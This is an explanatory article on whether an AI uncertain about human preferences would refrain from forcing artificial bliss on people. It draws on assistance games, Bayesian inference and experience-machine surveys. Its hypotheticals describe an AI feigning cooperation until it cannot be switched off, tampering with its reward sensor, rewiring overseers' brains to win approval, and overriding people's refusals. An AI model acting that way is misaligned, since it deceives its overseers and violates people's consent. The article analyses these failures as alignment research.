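# Would an AI uncertain about human preferences refrain from wireheading people?

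## What does it mean for an AI to wirehead people, and what is an assistance agent?

Wireheading people means giving them pleasure through direct brain stimulation, drugs or illusion instead of through the things that normally cause it. In a thought experiment about badly chosen goals, AI safety writers describe an AI that is told to maximize human happiness and might impose forced bliss, meaning permanent artificial pleasure for everyone, whether or not they had agreed to it.

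An assistance agent is a machine designed to satisfy a person's preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what the person does. One argument for this design is that the agent would not force bliss on people, because it would treat their refusals of drugs and illusions as evidence that they do not want it. Whether this is true depends on how the agent represents its uncertainty and interprets people's behaviour.

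### The experiments behind the word

In 1953 the psychologist James Olds, newly arrived at McGill University, set out to study an area of the rat midbrain that controls sleep, but one of his electrodes missed its target. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints his account of the experiment. Olds gave the rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it walked into corner A of a large box, and the rat kept going back to that corner. He could steer it to almost any spot by giving it another shock for each step in the direction he chose. After withholding food for 24 hours, he put the rat in a T-shaped maze, with mash at the end of both arms and the stimulation halfway down the right one. The rat ran to the halfway point and stopped there without ever going on to the food.

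Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, first reported the effect, and Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, measured its strength by letting rats deliver the current themselves. When the pedal delivered no current, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the box's only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, rates reached 7,000 an hour at the most effective sites. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the next pedal, and tolerated more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate for a meal. The effect varied with the site. A rat with its electrode in one part of the forebrain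 pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session but still only 1,000 times when it had the pedal for a whole day, which Olds interpreted as genuine satiation.

The science-fiction writer Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in a 1969 story about a man who appears to have starved to death while running current into his pleasure centre. Retellings of the rat experiments often end with similar deaths. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, states that some of the rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst. The rat in Olds's 48-hour record stopped to sleep, though the review *Dopamine and Beyond* confirms that rats will choose the stimulation over food and water.

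It is less certain that the rats were in bliss. Olds at first took their lever-pressing as a sign of pleasure. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* summarizes later studies, which suggest that the current produced "wanting", a drive to get more, and not necessarily "liking", the enjoyment itself. In people, too, wanting can increase without liking. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reports that L-DOPA, a drug that produces surges of dopamine in the brain, does not raise ordinary people's ratings of how much pleasure they feel. The rats are therefore poor evidence that an animal enjoys whatever it works hardest to get. The thought experiment still works, because it needs only some intervention that produces real pleasure, and an advanced AI could presumably find one.

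### Tampering with a reward signal, and wireheading people

In AI research, "wireheading" more often refers to something a machine does to itself. Reinforcement learning trains a system by sending it a numerical reward when it does well. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one could alter its sensor to always report 1, without playing chess. This is also called reward tampering.

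A machine wireheads people when it alters human brains or surroundings rather than its own sensors. AISafety.info gives the example of an AI with the goal "make humans happy" that pumps everyone full of heroin. Solving reward tampering does not solve this problem. Everitt and Hutter contrast the reward-seeking chess program with a "utility agent", which ranks states of the world directly and so gains nothing from a false sensor reading. If that agent's utility function (a rule that assigns each outcome a number) equals the amount of pleasure in human heads, it has no incentive to deceive itself, but it still has an incentive to produce pleasure by whatever means yields the most. The argument about assistance agents concerns only the wireheading of people.

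### Why a fixed goal of happiness leads to forced bliss

The best-known version of the example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an AI with the final goal "make us happy" might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains and keep them on a permanent "bliss loop". Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which the machine achieves the goal as its programmers wrote it, but in a way they never considered.

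In an example with invented numbers, the machine scores each person's happiness from 0 to 10 and maximizes the average. Life as it is scores 6. Better medicine, more leisure and less loneliness would raise it to 7, and electrodes would raise it to 10. If the machine offers the electrodes and one person in five accepts, while everyone else gets the better ordinary life, the average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6. If it implants them in everyone, the average is 10. The voluntary scheme scores lower because four people in five refuse. The calculation gives no weight to consent, so the machine would treat their likely resistance as a practical obstacle to plan around.

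Bostrom accepts that a highly intelligent AI that wireheads people "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its goal is to make people happy, and it would use its knowledge of what the programmers meant only as a means to that goal, for instance to appear cooperative until nobody can switch it off. Prohibiting the unwanted method is not enough either. In a similar example from Bostrom, an AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into a permanent grin. If the programmers rule out direct interference with the face, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls the face.

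The example assumes that "happiness" in the machine's goal means a pleasant state of mind. A definition that required real friendships or achievements would give the electrodes a low score. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, answers that a programmer would have to spell out any such definition in code, down to mathematical operators and memory addresses, and nobody knows how. Richard Loosemore, according to Danaher, also objects that the whole scenario presupposes a style of AI that developers need not adopt. This objection has some force, because the dominant method for training AI assistants, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AssistanceZero*, rewards the responses that human raters prefer and involves no written definition of happiness. The happiness maximizer is best read as a limiting case that isolates what goes wrong when a capable machine has a fixed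 goal that is slightly off. Learning more about people makes such a machine better at predicting them but doesn't change its goal.

### The assistance game

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed to remove the fixed goal. In Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he restates three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019):

1. The machine has a single objective, to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
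2. At the start, the machine does not know what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate source of information about what they prefer.

Pleasure has no special standing here. It counts to the extent that people prefer it.

The mathematical form of these principles is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it under the name in their title, which researchers shorten to CIRL. It is a game for two players, a human H and a robot R, with these parts:

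- a set of states the world can be in;
- a set of actions for H and another for R;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once both have acted;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where each parameter θ stands for one way the human's preferences might be;
- a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which gives a number for each state s and pair of actions, given θ;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
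- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The starting state and θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. The robot's strategy can depend only on the states and actions so far, so the reward defines its success but the robot can't observe it. The distribution over θ is the robot's prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. The values of θ with nonzero probability make up its hypothesis space.

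A robot can share a person's reward function without sharing their tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot which watches someone in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself. The robot's objective is always to maximize the human's reward, and only its estimate of what the human finds rewarding changes.

In one of their examples, a human wants some mix of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ somewhere between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If the robot considers every θ equally likely, its average estimate is 0.5, so 90 paperclips have an expected value of 45 and the mixed batch has a value of 50. The robot should therefore make the mixed batch. But suppose it sees the human make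 two paperclips and assumes that the human picked the most valuable pair. Then θ must be at least 0.5, the average estimate rises to 0.75, and 90 paperclips have an expected value of 67.5, so the robot should make 90 paperclips instead.

The human can do better than act naturally, though. Suppose someone's θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Making two paperclips earns 1.04, but it prompts the robot to make 90 more, worth 46.8. Making one of each earns only 1, but if the robot takes this as a sign of balanced tastes, it will produce the mixed batch, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2. The shared reward leads the human to teach and the robot to learn, without anyone programming a rule for either. For the same reason, a robot in an assistance game may do better to ask than to act.

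Most work on assistance games has used very small worlds, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in Minecraft, a block-building game, with more than 10^400 possible goals. Each goal is a different house that the human can see and the assistant cannot. In tests with a simulated human, their assistant built about 27 per cent of the target house and reduced the human's building actions from about 200 to 158. It also reduced the work of real players. So assistance agents exist, but the preferences they have had to infer are about where to put blocks.

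### Learning preferences from choices

The robot revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose an assistant does not know whether Ana prefers tea or coffee, and starts by giving each a probability of one half. It assumes that a tea-lover with both on offer picks tea 80 per cent of the time, and that a coffee-lover picks tea 20 per cent of the time. Ana picks tea. The rule is:

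P(tea-lover | picked tea) = P(picked tea | tea-lover) × P(tea-lover) / P(picked tea)

The vertical bar means "given that". The top line is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The bottom line is the overall chance that Ana picks tea, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The result, 0.8, is called the posterior, which means the probability after the evidence. It serves as the prior for the next observation. A second tea raises it to about 0.94, and a coffee on the third day brings it back to 0.8.

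Any assistance agent's conclusions depend on its starting probabilities and on how differently people with different preferences would behave. If the assistant had given "tea-lover" a probability of only 0.1 at the start, it would have reached about 0.31 after the first tea. If the café had run out of coffee, both tea-lovers and coffee-lovers would have ordered tea, so the assistant would have learned nothing about Ana's preference from her order.

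The 80 and 20 per cent are assumptions about Ana, and an agent needs some principled way to arrive at them. The agent's account of how preferences produce behaviour, mistakes included, is its rationality model. Perfect rationality would be the simplest choice, but it is brittle: a single coffee would prove beyond doubt that Ana is no tea-lover. The common alternative treats people as "noisily rational". They choose better options more often, but not always. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the usual form, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. With a parameter β for how reliably the person chooses well, the formula is:

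P(a | θ) = exp(β × Q(a, θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′, θ))

Q(a, θ) is the value of action a to a person with preferences θ, and the sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ open to that person. A tea-lover to whom tea is worth one unit more than coffee picks tea 50 per cent of the time at β = 0, 73 per cent at β = 1, and more than 99 per cent at β = 5. The 80 per cent in the example corresponds to a β of about 1.4. If tea is worth three units more, she picks it 95 per cent of the time at β = 1, so the model predicts fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

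A high β therefore lets the agent draw strong conclusions from a single choice. With a β near zero, each choice shifts its beliefs only slightly, so it needs many more choices to learn as much. At β = 0.1, Ana would have to order 14 more teas than coffees before the assistant reached 0.8, which took only one order in the example above. It would learn nothing from watching her only if β were exactly 0. The assistance game does not require a particular value of β, or even this formula. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve such games that also drops the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. Laidlaw and colleagues based their model of the player partly on data, and got the best results by combining imitation of human players with a search over possible moves.

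## Why would an assistance agent be expected not to force bliss on people?

An assistant that can learn from Ana's orders whether she prefers tea or coffee could, by the same method, learn whether she would want electrodes in her brain. The argument that it would not implant them against her will has six steps:

1. The agent's only goal is to give people what they prefer, which may or may not be pleasure.
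2. The agent does not know at the start what people prefer. It gives some probability to the hedonism hypothesis, that people ultimately prefer only pleasant experience, whatever causes it. It also gives some to the alternatives, on which people care where their pleasure comes from, or care about choosing for themselves.
3. What people do is evidence of what they prefer.
4. People often turn down drugs and illusions that would give them pleasure. They would do so less often if the hedonism hypothesis were true.
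5. The agent therefore concludes that people probably do not want forced bliss.
6. Where the agent is still unsure, it can ask. Asking costs little, and permanent bliss would be a very large loss to someone who did not want it, so asking first has a higher expected value than acting.

If all six steps hold, the agent gives bliss at most to people who say they want it.

The first three steps apply Russell's principles to pleasure. The six-step argument as a whole is mostly a reconstruction, because Russell discusses wireheading in a different context and the closest match to step 4 is a reader's comment on a 2015 blog post. An objection to the argument is therefore not always an objection to Russell.

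Step 1 matters more than it seems to because it concerns preferences rather than the quality of experience. In a profile in Quanta Magazine, Russell traces his approach to an idea he had in 2014, that the purpose of AI was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience." A machine with that fixed goal would be uncomfortably close to Bostrom's happiness maximizer, since electrodes might well improve the quality of experience. The principles Russell later published refer to preferences instead. Someone can prefer that her friends really like her, and a perfect illusion of friendship would not satisfy that preference, however good it felt.

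### What evidence and deference would each achieve alone

Steps 3 to 5 rely on evidence the agent already has, while step 6 relies on evidence it could still get. Step 6 leads to deference, which means the agent lets the human decide, either by asking first or by accepting a veto or shutdown. The two arguments can succeed or fail separately.

Suppose the agent scores one person's ordinary life as 0. Permanent bliss is worth +100 to her if the hedonism hypothesis is true of her and −100 if it is false. An agent that gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.6 expects implanting the electrodes to be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +20, so it implants them. If her past refusals lower the probability to 0.1, it expects −80 and leaves her alone, without having to ask her anything.

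But step 5 only leads the agent to think that she probably does not want the electrodes, which may not be enough to stop it from implanting them. If pleasure is all that matters to her, permanent bliss might be far better than any ordinary life. If its value in that case is +1,000, and its value otherwise stays at −100, an agent that gives the first case a probability of 0.1 expects 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 100 = +10. It would implant the electrodes even though it is 90 per cent sure that she does not want them. With these values, the agent would refrain only if the evidence pushed the probability below about 0.09. The evidence strand therefore depends on how good and how bad the agent thinks bliss could be, as well as on how convincing the refusals are.

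In theory, the agent can solve this problem by asking. If asking has no drawbacks and she knows what she wants, the agent can provide bliss only if she says yes, which has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, compared with 10 if it acts without asking. Asking is also better in the first example before the agent has seen any refusals, with an expected value of 60 compared with 20 for acting. So deference could prevent forced bliss even if nobody had ever refused a drug.

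Deference alone would secure only people's consent. An agent that merely deferred to people would have no reason to think bliss is bad for them, so it might offer electrodes to everyone and implant them in whoever accepted. Even consent is not guaranteed, because an uncertain agent does not always want people's answer before it acts. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why such an agent might not defer: it might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

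Uncertainty gives no protection if the agent can never get more evidence about its objective. Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that such an agent can replace the uncertain objective with its average and pursue that as if it were definite. The agent does this when it arrives at +10 and decides to use the electrodes. For Russell, the main difference between his model and the standard one is that the machine keeps getting information about preferences from people while it runs.

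Russell also cites work by Shah and colleagues (2019) that suggests a more general reason for caution. A robot that does not know how much people value some feature of the world will generally avoid changing it. Even if it knows nothing about their preferences, it will take actions that widen their choices. Forced bliss would change almost everything about a person's life and leave her with hardly any choices. But this reason for caution is strongest while the agent is ignorant, because an agent that had become confident in the hedonism hypothesis would no longer regard the value of those changes as unknown.

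### Russell's answer to a machine that seizes its rewards

Russell's *Human Compatible* discusses wireheading in which a machine that gets its rewards from people takes control of them to get more. Russell answers that a reward signal is information about the reward, not the reward itself. An assistance agent seeks the actual reward, so it would gain nothing by forging the signal and would lose information.

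Suppose a person approves plans by pressing a button, which she does 90 per cent of the time when a plan is good for her and 20 per cent of the time when it is not. If an agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that a plan is good and sees her press the button, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. If the agent instead takes control of her hand and makes her press the button every time, the probability stays at 0.5, because she would press it whether the plan was good or bad. Forcing her to press the button does not improve the plan, and it destroys the agent's means of finding out whether the plan is good.

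This is a strong reply to the worry that a machine would force people to report satisfaction. It does not settle whether people prefer bliss, because electrodes can give a person real pleasure as well as make her say that she is satisfied. Russell's distinction between signal and reward deals with what she says. If the hedonism hypothesis is true, her pleasure is what she prefers, and an agent that produces it has increased the actual reward. An agent could understand Russell's distinction and still not know whether pleasure is the reward. To find out, it needs evidence about what people want, preferably from before anyone interfered with their brains.

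### Would people's wish for autonomy protect them?

In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell says that in the long run, people do not want to be enfeebled, or to depend on machines so much that they lose their capabilities and autonomy. A properly designed machine would therefore intervene only to the extent that it preserved human autonomy. If he is right, an assistance agent would have a reason not to force bliss on people regardless of how they feel about artificial pleasure. Russell also expects machines to learn about preferences from books, including the choices that characters make in novels, so the agent would have much more evidence than people's refusals of drugs.

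In the same interview, Russell comes closer to the subject of bliss when discussing machines. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggests that conscious AI systems could be designed to be extremely happy whenever they satisfied human preferences. Russell replies that we would not want a human being to be kept on "happy drugs" as a contented servant with no freedom. This is a moral objection, and he does not present it as a conclusion an assistance agent would reach. But the agent could count such objections as evidence of what people prefer.

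Russell says a machine that respects autonomy would sometimes refuse to tie your shoelaces and tell you to do it yourself, as parents do with a child. Wiblin finds the image patronizing, and Russell agrees that parent and child are the wrong model for people and machines. But the example shows that protecting autonomy can conflict with deferring to people. The machine overrules a person's request because it has inferred that she has a deeper preference for staying capable. By the same reasoning, another agent might infer that her deepest preference is for pleasure and overrule her refusal of the electrodes. The wish for autonomy protects people only if the agent correctly infers that they have it and how much it matters to them.

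Russell also doubts that this wish would last. He argues that our culture rewards learning and competence mostly because they are useful, and that both might decay very quickly once machines do everything useful, unless people act to prevent it. If an agent relied on people's present attachment to their skills, its help might weaken that attachment by making the skills unnecessary.

### The dispute over the dopamine drip

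In a 2012 *New Yorker* article, Gary Marcus wrote that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip." Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, calls this scenario incoherent because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and also think that benevolence might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. He argues that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed to make everyone happy this way.

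Loosemore's remedy is "checking code", a part of the program that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already considered this idea and saw that an AI whose goal is for its programmers to be satisfied with its code might find it easiest to rewire their brains. Loosemore replies that an AI that is supposed to check before it acts should not rewire anyone before it checks. That is fair if the check is a firm rule, but it does not explain why the AI would seek an honest answer. Russell's distinction explains this, because a "yes" from a rewired programmer carries no information about what the programmer prefers.

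Loosemore mainly argues that an intelligent machine would know its reasoning can go wrong. If the programmers objected to the drip, the machine would treat their objection as a sign of error. He thinks the scenario works only if the machine answers "I don't care", and he calls the assumption behind that answer the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. But a machine like Bostrom's happiness maximizer would not count the drip as an error, since the drip achieves the goal it was given. Loosemore's prediction fits an assistance agent much better, because that agent would treat the objections as evidence about its goal.

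Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, defends part of Loosemore's case, arguing that an AI that understood "make people happy" so badly would have failed much simpler instructions during training, and nobody would have given it power. One participant in Sotala's discussion thread about the essay, *New essay summarizing some of my latest thoughts on AI safety*, made the same point as Bostrom, that an AI might understand the instruction and still not want to follow it. Sotala replied that he knew of the problem but that it was outside the scope of the essay. An assistance game avoids this problem by assuming that the machine has people's preferences as its goal, which leaves open whether developers can build such a machine.

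The comments below the essay come closest to the six-step argument. A commenter, Vadim, imagined an AI trained on examples that never involved mind-altering drugs. "Maximize dopamine in the brain" might fit all of them. Asked whether dopamine drips were a good idea, the AI might even answer "no" because it predicted that this answer would produce the most dopamine in the questioner. Sotala replied that hardly anyone learns about dopamine drips in childhood, yet most people reject the idea as soon as they hear it. They must have generalized from ordinary cases, and an AI that had learned enough from the same cases might do the same. He allowed that this could fail if people rely on some source of information the AI lacks, and Vadim thought it almost certain that they do.

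Vadim suggested studying what people do instead of how they judge particular situations. People have not chosen to develop and mass-produce dopamine drips, and he took this as evidence that dopamine levels do not represent their values. This is close to step 4, though he added that people might avoid the drips for purely instrumental reasons. Sotala suggested an AI that acts only when it is highly confident that its overseer will approve, an idea he took from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. This resembles step 6, except that Sotala would require the AI to seek approval, while an assistance agent is supposed to ask because asking serves its goal.

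Another commenter objected that people often sell sugar and take drugs. If refusals count against the hedonism hypothesis, acceptances must count for it. A participant in the separate discussion thread did not find the dopamine drip obviously undesirable, and doubted that asking would help if the AI's owners were uncertain or wrong. They also worried about the opposite failure, where humanity decides after centuries of philosophy that it does want dopamine drips and the AI refuses to provide them. An agent could avoid this if it kept asking instead of following a fixed rule against drips.

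Vadim's point about instrumental reasons is harder to answer, because a choice does not show why someone made it. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, illustrates the difficulty with a change in American property law. The law traditionally gave landowners control of all the airspace above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because it opened up air travel without costing landowners much. Someone who knew that people had preferred unlimited ownership, but not why, could not have worked out that they would accept the change. An assistance agent that knows only that people refuse heroin has a similar problem. If they refuse because heroin is addictive and ruins their health, the agent can infer little from their refusals about whether they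 would want a form of bliss that did neither.

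## How much do refusals of drugs and illusions tell the agent?

The agent learns almost as little from a refusal of heroin as it did from Ana's order when the café had run out of coffee, because the competing hypotheses predict the refusal almost equally well. Someone who cared only about pleasure would still have good reason to avoid a drug that ruins most of her future pleasure.

Suppose the agent starts by giving the hedonism hypothesis a probability of 50 per cent, which is a convenient figure and not a measured one. It expects a person to refuse heroin with probability 0.90 if the hypothesis is true and 0.95 if it is false. After one refusal, Bayes' rule gives:

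P(hedonism | refused heroin) = (0.90 × 0.5) / (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.49

The refusal has moved the agent from 50 per cent to about 49.

Now suppose someone offers the same person a pleasure machine that causes no addiction, illness or hangover. If she wanted only pleasure, she would usually accept, so the agent might put the probability of a refusal at 0.2, to allow for fear and misunderstanding. If she wanted other things as well, the agent might put it at 0.8. A refusal now lowers the probability of the hedonism hypothesis to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20 per cent.

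Even this may not protect her. With the earlier values of +1,000 and −100 for bliss, the agent would refrain only if the probability of hedonism fell below about 0.09. That would require a second refusal of the safe machine, independent of the first, which would lower the probability to about 0.06. But nobody has built such a machine, so the agent can observe many refusals of heroin but none of the refusals that would be most informative.

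### A hundred refusals with one cause

Many pieces of weak evidence might together tell an agent a lot. Their combined effect is easier to calculate using odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50 per cent is odds of 1. Each observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a refusal of heroin, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.947.

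If the agent sees 100 people refuse heroin and multiplies the odds on hedonism by 0.947 each time, those odds fall to about 1 to 220. It would then be more than 99.5 per cent sure that people want something besides pleasure, on evidence that barely distinguishes the two hypotheses.

Multiplying the ratios wrongly treats the refusals as independent. It is correct only if, given that the hypothesis is true, and likewise given that it is false, one person's refusal doesn't change the probability that the next person will refuse. But nearly everyone has heard the same warnings about heroin. In the extreme case, its reputation puts off either everybody or nobody. Suppose the chance that it puts off everybody is 90 per cent if the hedonism hypothesis is true and 95 per cent if it is false. The probability that one person refuses is the same as before, but the probability that all 100 refuse is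 now equal to it. The odds are therefore 0.947 after the first refusal, and the other 99 don't change them.

The truth is somewhere between these two calculations, because some people have their own reasons for refusing. To find out where, the agent would need to know why people refuse, which it can't learn from a refusal alone.

### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a cleaner test in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described a machine that "would give you any experience you desired" (reprinted in Rowland 2017, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*). You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it would seem to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life. He stipulated that other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay behind.

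Someone who wanted only pleasure would still have reasons to refuse heroin, but the machine removes most of them. Nozick expected people to refuse the machine anyway. He thought that we want to do certain things and not just experience doing them, that we want to be a certain sort of person, and that we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could make.

Philosophers have mostly used the thought experiment against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain affect how well a person's life goes for her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people's preference for reality does not by itself show that reality is good for them. An assistance agent can ignore this gap in the argument because it needs information only about what people prefer.

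In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2014) put Nozick's original scenario to 79 people, and 84 per cent refused to plug in. The reasons they gave weaken this evidence against the hedonism hypothesis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of those who refused had disregarded the terms of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Someone who wanted only pleasure would also refuse a machine she expected to break down.

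People may also refuse because the thought of being plugged in is itself unpleasant. Nozick asked readers to set this distress aside, but people put off going to the dentist for the same sort of reason, even when they know they would be better off afterwards. So some people might refuse the machine because they want pleasure but give too much weight to the next few minutes.

### How the answers change with the question

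*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) separates two criticisms of Nozick's argument. The first is that most people do not prefer reality when researchers ask a cleaner version of the question. The second is that even if most people do prefer reality, the best explanation is not that they value it. The first criticism challenges the agent's observation that people prefer reality. The second challenges its estimate of how likely that observation would be if people wanted only pleasure.

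The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the second point in 2010 by reversing the scenario. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, because of a mix-up, and could either stay or return to real life. The wording that McConnell Center's *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022) quotes promises to remove the memory of the conversation from anyone who stays. There were three versions, with 24 students each:

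- Students who heard nothing about their real lives were almost evenly divided, with 54 per cent choosing to leave the machine.
- If their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent chose to leave.
- If they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 per cent chose to leave.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 per cent figure, which makes the effect of reversing the scenario look much larger than it was. The samples were also so small that the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. Still, if people refuse to enter the machine mainly because they value reality, far more than half should have left it when the life outside was no worse than ordinary. De Brigard attributed the result to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer the way things are simply because they are that way.

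The Monaco version is also hard to explain under the hedonism hypothesis. It offered students reality and, presumably, a great deal of pleasure, and half of them turned it down. The students may have been attached to the lives they knew, whether those lives were real or not. If most people refuse any drastic change, the agent should expect refusals of the machine under both hypotheses. Suppose this reluctance raises the probability of a refusal from 0.2 to 0.7 if people want only pleasure, and from 0.8 to 0.9 if they do not. One refusal then lowers the probability of the hedonism hypothesis from 50 per cent to 44 per cent, instead of to 20 per cent as before.

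Rowland points out that De Brigard's scenario makes status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing the bias. Weijers tried to remove it in both directions by asking 82 people to advise a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose one or the other for good. Ignoring the effect on everyone else, 54.5 per cent said the machine would be best for him.

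*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), a set of conference slides, breaks down the gap of about 40 percentage points between this result and the one for Nozick's scenario. Removing irrelevant details accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and splitting the stranger's past evenly for another 12. Status quo bias therefore explains some of the refusals, but probably not most, unless choosing for a stranger works by reducing the same bias. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) notes that some people who reject the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it. Löhr found that professional philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across versions of the question.

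Rowland has a different explanation for Weijers's result. Life in the machine was far more enjoyable than Boris's real life, so people who value both pleasure and reality could have decided that the extra pleasure was worth it. To test this, Rowland gave 81 people a version in which both lives were equally happy, and 73 of them chose reality. If people cared only about pleasure, they should have been indifferent, and about half should have chosen each life.

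The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland reasonably replies that the participants also explained their choices, and that only one of the 73 thought it made no difference. But the study suggests only that people give reality some weight, and doesn't show how much. Even someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should choose reality, just in case, when doing so means giving up no pleasure. An agent considering permanent bliss needs to know how much weight people give reality, because bliss would be far more pleasant than ordinary life, and a small preference for reality would not outweigh the difference.

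### Pills, families and pure pleasure

In experiments by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29 per cent of people were willing to enter an experience machine, 53 per cent would take an "experience pill", and 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their abilities. The last figure suggests that few people object to artificial intervention as such. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the experience pill should not be compared with the machine, because the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. People offered the pill are therefore choosing between pleasure and having feelings that fit the situation. The pill, which about half would take, may still be the more relevant case for the agent, because it is close to a harmless version of the drugs that people refuse.

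Weijers also tested whether people refuse the machine because they do not want to lose the people they know. He asked 140 American online workers whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would give them a vastly more enjoyable life, free of health problems, among simulated versions of their favourite people. Forty-two per cent said yes. Another 101 people read the same offer but were also told that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own and would be out of contact for good. In this group, 68 per cent said yes. Much of the apparent preference for reality may therefore be a preference for being with particular people.

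This is a problem for the argument that an assistance agent would refrain, because an AI that imposed bliss on everyone would create much the same situation as in Weijers's second version, except that the relatives in his scenario had chosen to go.

To see how much the wording matters, suppose that some share h of people want only pleasure and that the agent keeps its original figures of 0.2 and 0.8. The refusal rate it expects is 0.2h + 0.8(1 − h). It can solve this for h, using the refusal rate from each survey:

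| Scenario | Refused | Share who want only pleasure, if the agent's figures are right |
|---|---|---|
| Hindriks and Douven, experience machine | 71% | 15% |
| Weijers, personal machine | 58% | 37% |
| Hindriks and Douven, experience pill | 47% | 55% |
| Weijers, advice to Boris | 45.5% | 58% |
| Weijers, family and friends already gone | 32% | 80% |

Under the formula, at most 80 per cent of people can refuse, but 84 per cent refused Nozick's original machine. Different samples might explain some of the variation between surveys, but people's deepest preferences can hardly change this much with the wording of a question. More likely, many people who want things besides pleasure will accept a pleasant illusion on good enough terms, and the agent's two fixed probabilities are wrong. An agent that used those probabilities could reach almost any conclusion, depending on which survey it read.

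*The Universal pure pleasure machine* (Inglis, 2021) argues that none of these scenarios tests hedonism, because they offer much more than pleasure. Inside Nozick's machine, a person could still pursue truth, beauty or philosophy, or at least seem to. Inglis instead described a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure with no simulated world, and only about 5 per cent of respondents thought this would be a good future. This scenario is the closest to putting electrodes in everyone's brain, and it provides the best survey evidence that people do not want that. But respondents were judging a future for all of humanity, so some who would accept the same pleasure for themselves may have rejected it on moral grounds.

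Philosophers try to exclude such moral grounds because they are asking what makes a life good for the person living it. Their studies treat an answer such as "I have responsibilities to others" as a failure to follow the instructions. An assistance agent should not discard that answer. A woman who turns down bliss because her children need her has a preference that bliss would not satisfy, which is direct evidence against the hedonism hypothesis. Surveys that exclude such answers therefore omit some of the evidence that would be most useful to the agent.

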